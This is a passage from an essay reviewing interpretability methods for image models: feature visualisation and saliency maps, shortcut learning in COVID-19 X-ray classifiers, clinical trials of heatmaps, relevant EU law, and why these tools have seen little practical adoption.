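Another experiment in the paper does test some of the labels. The researchers examined seven ImageNet classes that earlier work had linked to misleading cues. In a circuit for "freight car", they switched off a feature they had labelled as graffiti, and they did the same kind of thing for the other classes. They then tested whether the model gave higher scores to photographs of the real object than to photographs containing only the misleading cue. The share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 85.4% to 90.4% on average,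 while its overall accuracy barely changed (84.8% against 84.9%). A method that examined all the training images for each class ranked 91.7% of pairs correctly. The improvement supports labels such as "graffiti", because switching off an unrelated feature would be unlikely to reduce this error. However, the researchers knew which classes had a problem before they looked.

### Forming hypotheses and confirming them

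Geirhos and colleagues would use feature visualisation only to suggest hypotheses, whereas Olah and colleagues argue that it establishes a causal link, because everything in a synthetic image is there to make the unit fire more. They consider synthetic images and exemplars together quite strong evidence, since exemplars show how the unit responds in practice and may reveal a second kind of image that activates it.

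Their causal argument would be stronger if methods used no prior, because a prior can add details that have no effect on the unit, like the right-hand pixel in the two-pixel example. A synthetic image shows that its contents together activate the unit, but some of the visible parts may contribute nothing.

Even an image made without a prior may not distinguish between two explanations. If unit 379 detected clocks, its synthetic image would probably contain curves too, so a curve in the image does little to rule clocks out. A drawing of a plain curve is much better evidence, because the unit should respond to it more strongly if it detects curves than if it detects clocks. The researcher also formed the hypothesis by looking at the synthetic image, so that image can't be an independent test of it.

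A method for suggesting hypotheses can still be valuable if its suggestions are often right. *Curve Detectors* reports that the researchers understood the basics of the curve units at first glance, and that months of further work supported what they first thought. They conclude that synthetic images and exemplars usually reveal a unit's main function within seconds. The curve units are a favourable example, though, because they lie in an early layer and respond to a shape that is easy to draw. A unit in a later layer looked like another curve detector until exemplars showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

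For most of the units and features described here, exemplars would probably have suggested the same hypothesis, which fits the finding that exemplars help people predict activations at least as well as synthetic images do. Synthetic images made a clearer difference when photographs couldn't easily show what was unnecessary or wrong, as with the missing bird and the swapped colours. They also helped when photographs were limited, as in experiments on animals. In all of these fairly specific circumstances, the researchers still needed an edited photograph, a known fault or a recording to check whether what they inferred from the image was right.

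## Are these tools used outside research, and what holds them back?

Companies that explain their models' outputs have mostly done so for their own engineers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams didn't use explanation tools, and the others described how their organisations had used them. Engineers typically used explanations to check a model before release, while the people affected by its decisions rarely saw any.

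The most common explanations were scores for how much each input mattered, usually calculated with SHAP or a closely related method. Only two of the eight uses the paper lists involved images. The others included loans, insurance and online reviews.

None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had deployed a technique that explains a model as a whole, although some had studied such techniques in research. Feature visualisation is one of these techniques because it shows what a unit responds to in general. But the study focused on explanations of single outputs, and most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI. The interviews are also several years old, so they don't show whether companies have adopted feature visualisation since.

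One company, which analyses video of drivers' faces, had tried what it called feature visualisation. The techniques it described trace gradients back to regions of a video frame, so they were saliency maps. Its engineers used them to check that a smile detector relied on the driver's mouth. They also found that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The maps were useful because the engineers already knew which part of the face each detector should rely on.

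Some doctors use explanation tools too. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with 26 regular users, 14 of them doctors working with models that diagnose disease. But all 14 were also researchers, so the interviews are weak evidence of how the tools are used in ordinary medical care.

### Finding shortcuts in chest X-rays

Medical imaging is a demanding test of saliency maps because mistakes are serious and specialists can say which part of an image shows the disease. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study in which Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays. They compared the highlighted areas with outlines drawn by radiologists, and had other radiologists draw outlines as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally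 the best method, but all seven located the disease less accurately than the radiologists did. The gap was largest for small or complicated shapes.

This is good evidence that doctors shouldn't use such maps to find the edge of a lesion. It is weaker evidence that they misrepresent the network, because the network may have based its answer on something other than the lesion.

That happened with several networks that appeared to detect COVID-19. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, first released in 2020, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied the approach of published systems. One of their training sets combined X-rays of infected patients, from a public collection assembled largely from journal figures and websites, with X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. A network could therefore get the right answer by recognising an image's source.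 Their second set came from a single region and looked less vulnerable to this problem.

The performance measure was the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen infected patient higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one, so guessing would give 0.5. Networks trained on either set reached above 0.99 on new images from the same set, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other set.

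Saliency maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, and the letters radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

The researchers then swapped the letters between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. For the infected patient, the network's log odds of COVID-19 fell from 10.00 to 4.37, much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The odds fell by a factor of about 280, although the network still gave the disease a probability of almost 99%. The letters clearly influenced the network, but it also relied on other features.

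Saliency maps were useful in this case, and an edited image confirmed what they showed. The case also fits the finding from tests with planted faults that maps help most when people know what to look for. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the researchers suspected a shortcut before they made any maps, because of how other teams had collected their images.

DeGrave also says in the Allen School account that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent". Hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. Doctors had laboratory tests for COVID-19, and hospitals were wary of legal liability. Hospitals have no need for explanations of a model they don't use, however good the explanations are.

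### Do heatmaps improve diagnoses?

Many more studies have tested explanations with clinicians since then. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 of them, 23 of which were published in 2025. Of the 51 studies, 37 used heatmaps or other ways of scoring parts of the input. The median study had ten participants, and the reviewers judged only eight studies to have a low risk of bias.

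| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice, mostly as rated by clinicians | 22 | 20 |
| Protection against wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 |

The figure for diagnostic decisions overstates how much explanations help, because some studies compared clinicians who had both an AI's answer and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. When the neurosurgeons changed a decision because of the heatmap, their new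 answer was wrong 31% of the time.

Other careful studies in the review were no more encouraging. Among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy. The reviewers report that Grad-CAM heatmaps and predictions didn't change the diagnoses of 45 emergency doctors treating patients with suspected COVID-19. But another study in real or near-real clinical conditions, at three centres, found a significant improvement in grading narrowed neck arteries.

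A few trials have found benefits. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% and read the scans about 25% faster when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. But they always read each scan without the heatmap first, so the gains may have come from reading it a second time.

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone didn't improve the classification of suspicious breast lesions. A heatmap combined with the AI's level of certainty raised accuracy by 2.8%. Only four people took part, and their comments about their decisions suggest that the certainty mattered more than the heatmap.

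*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports the most convincing positive result, because it compared AI support with explanations to the same kind of AI support without them. With the explanations, the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists, which weights melanomas and harmless lesions equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. The explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's own, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary heatmap would have helped.

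### When the AI is wrong

Explanations would be especially valuable if they helped doctors notice an AI's mistakes, because doctors often miss them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

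*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) studied correct and incorrect suggestions with different amounts of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues report that, across the study's 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps didn't reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added. The experimenters had designed the heatmaps by hand, so this failure can't be due to a saliency method misrepresenting its network.

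In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 94 radiographers and students. To make the test realistic, they used an AI that had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 X-ray examinations in the study. Always answering "no pathology" would have been equally accurate. Participants first judged the images alone, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and later the AI's diagnosis and confidence. The feedback improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong or when students were judging images that showed a pathology.

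Ud Din and colleagues think explanations based on examples or medical concepts are more promising than heatmaps. Such explanations, like an altered scan showing what would have changed the diagnosis, may encourage a doctor to compare alternatives instead of looking only at the area the AI highlights. In three small studies of prostate MRI, radiologists rated heatmap-style explanations poorly but responded well to those based on medical concepts.

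The evidence is still thin, though. The review's most rigorous study of example-based explanations had 118 participants, but they weren't medical experts. Its largest study of concept-based explanations involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals, and the main result was that they rated the explanations as useful. Such ratings aren't enough, since the review also reports that 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six types of AI output.

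### What the law asks for

Legal rules give companies another reason to explain their models, but don't specify a method. Bhatt and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. They also found that financial regulations required banks to audit their models internally, and that data scientists saw explanations as one way to check whether a model was sound.

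The EU's AI Act sets further duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act also requires human oversight by people who are able to recognise the danger of relying too much on the system. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

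None of these rules specifically requires a saliency map or a feature visualisation. A heatmap might help an organisation interpret an output, but the trials give little reason to think it would prevent overreliance. Ud Din and colleagues discuss rules that treat explanations as a safety measure, and similarly conclude that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that any explanation makes a system safer.

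### Why haven't they spread further?

Critics often say, with good evidence, that researchers test these methods on tasks unlike the ones people need to do. Ud Din and colleagues rejected 90 papers at the last stage of their search because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, another 2026 review, examined 14 studies and found none that measured the effect on the people reading the mammograms or on their work. Five had checked only whether the explanations looked plausible. Tests with planted faults are closer to real auditing, but the testers still know that a fault exists.

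However, better tests wouldn't necessarily lead to wider use. Several of the better medical trials measured a realistic outcome and found that heatmaps made little difference, so the problem there was the explanations rather than the tests.

Another possible reason is that easier methods serve the same purpose. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want an interpretable model as a means to another goal, such as avoiding errors or bias, and that they can often pursue that goal in other ways, such as by examining the data and the model's results.

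The COVID-19 study partly supports this. Without any saliency maps, testing the networks on X-rays from other hospitals revealed a problem, and knowing where the training images came from was enough to suggest the cause. Engineers at a company in Bhatt and colleagues' study also needed no visual explanation to measure how much someone would have to alter a violent or sexual image before the company's detector missed it.

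But testing on new data has limits too. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a shortcut can work equally well in another hospital. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could score above chance in both by recognising a patient's sex. Testing on the second hospital's images wouldn't reveal this, and a heatmap might not either, since signs of a patient's sex can appear across much of a chest X-ray. Testing the network on men and women separately would be more direct, but someone would first have to suspect that sex mattered.

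For feature visualisation, exemplars are the obvious cheaper alternative, since they help people predict a unit's activation at least as well.

The lack of an agreed standard also makes it hard for a company to choose a method. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations often weren't clear about why they wanted an explanation, and that they judged explanations in different ways. For three of the eight listed uses, the criterion was completeness. SHAP satisfies this criterion by design, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that an explanation is accurate.

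Many organisations treated an expert's judgement as the correct answer instead. This helps when the expert notices a real mistake, as with the cheek detector. But it carries the same risk of confirmation bias as comparing maps with human annotations.

Labour is a more practical obstacle. Engineers at the driver-video company could study the heatmaps for one video, but they had about 100 million frames. At one second per frame, viewing them all would take one person about 16 years of full-time work. Averaging the heatmaps didn't help, because the same pixel might show a mouth in one frame and a window in another. The engineers considered having a computer group similar heatmaps, but people would still have had to label the groups.

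DeGrave's colleague Joseph Janizek told the Allen School that a medical model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its faults become clear only when someone looks at many. Checking hidden units takes even more work if each one needs the kind of investigation that researchers gave the curve detectors. Automatic descriptions could reduce this work, but someone still has to check them.

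Finally, models have changed faster than the methods for explaining them. Colin and colleagues note that large vision models such as CLIP and DINOv2 are increasingly used in medical decision support and autonomous driving. The 2017 method for feature visualisation works poorly on vision transformers, and newer methods have been tested less with people. The medical studies also lag behind the models. Ud Din and colleagues counted 101 uses of explanation methods in the 51 studies they reviewed. Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, accounted for 20 of these, and maps of a transformer's attention for only two.

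This may help explain why companies don't use feature visualisation now, but it can't be the original reason. When Bhatt and colleagues did their interviews, convolutional networks were still standard and the 2017 method worked on many of them, yet no interviewee had deployed it. It also doesn't explain the weak results for heatmaps, because methods such as occlusion and RISE need only a model's inputs and outputs and so work on transformers too.

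### Does the research have to be useful yet?

Supporters of basic research can reply that practical use is the wrong measure at this stage. Olah and colleagues would judge a method by whether it yields true statements. Some of those statements may become useful only once researchers have better tools or understand more of the network. The work on CLIP gives this reply some support, since researchers trying to understand the model also learned how written words could mislead it.

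This argument is a good reason not to abandon a method just because no company has bought it. It is a weaker defence of a method that has been tested for years without beating a simple alternative, since supporters of an unproductive line of research could say the same. Basic research also needs its own ways to check whether it is making progress.

Some laboratory teams have moved towards practical tests since 2025. In March of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in messages to a language model than a simpler method, a linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The team therefore gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, it argued for choosing research problems by their practical importance and measuring progress on concrete tasks.

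These experiments were on language models, and the task suited a classifier because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder might still be better for finding features that researchers didn't expect. The experiment with graffiti and freight cars doesn't show this, because the researchers already knew which classes had a problem.
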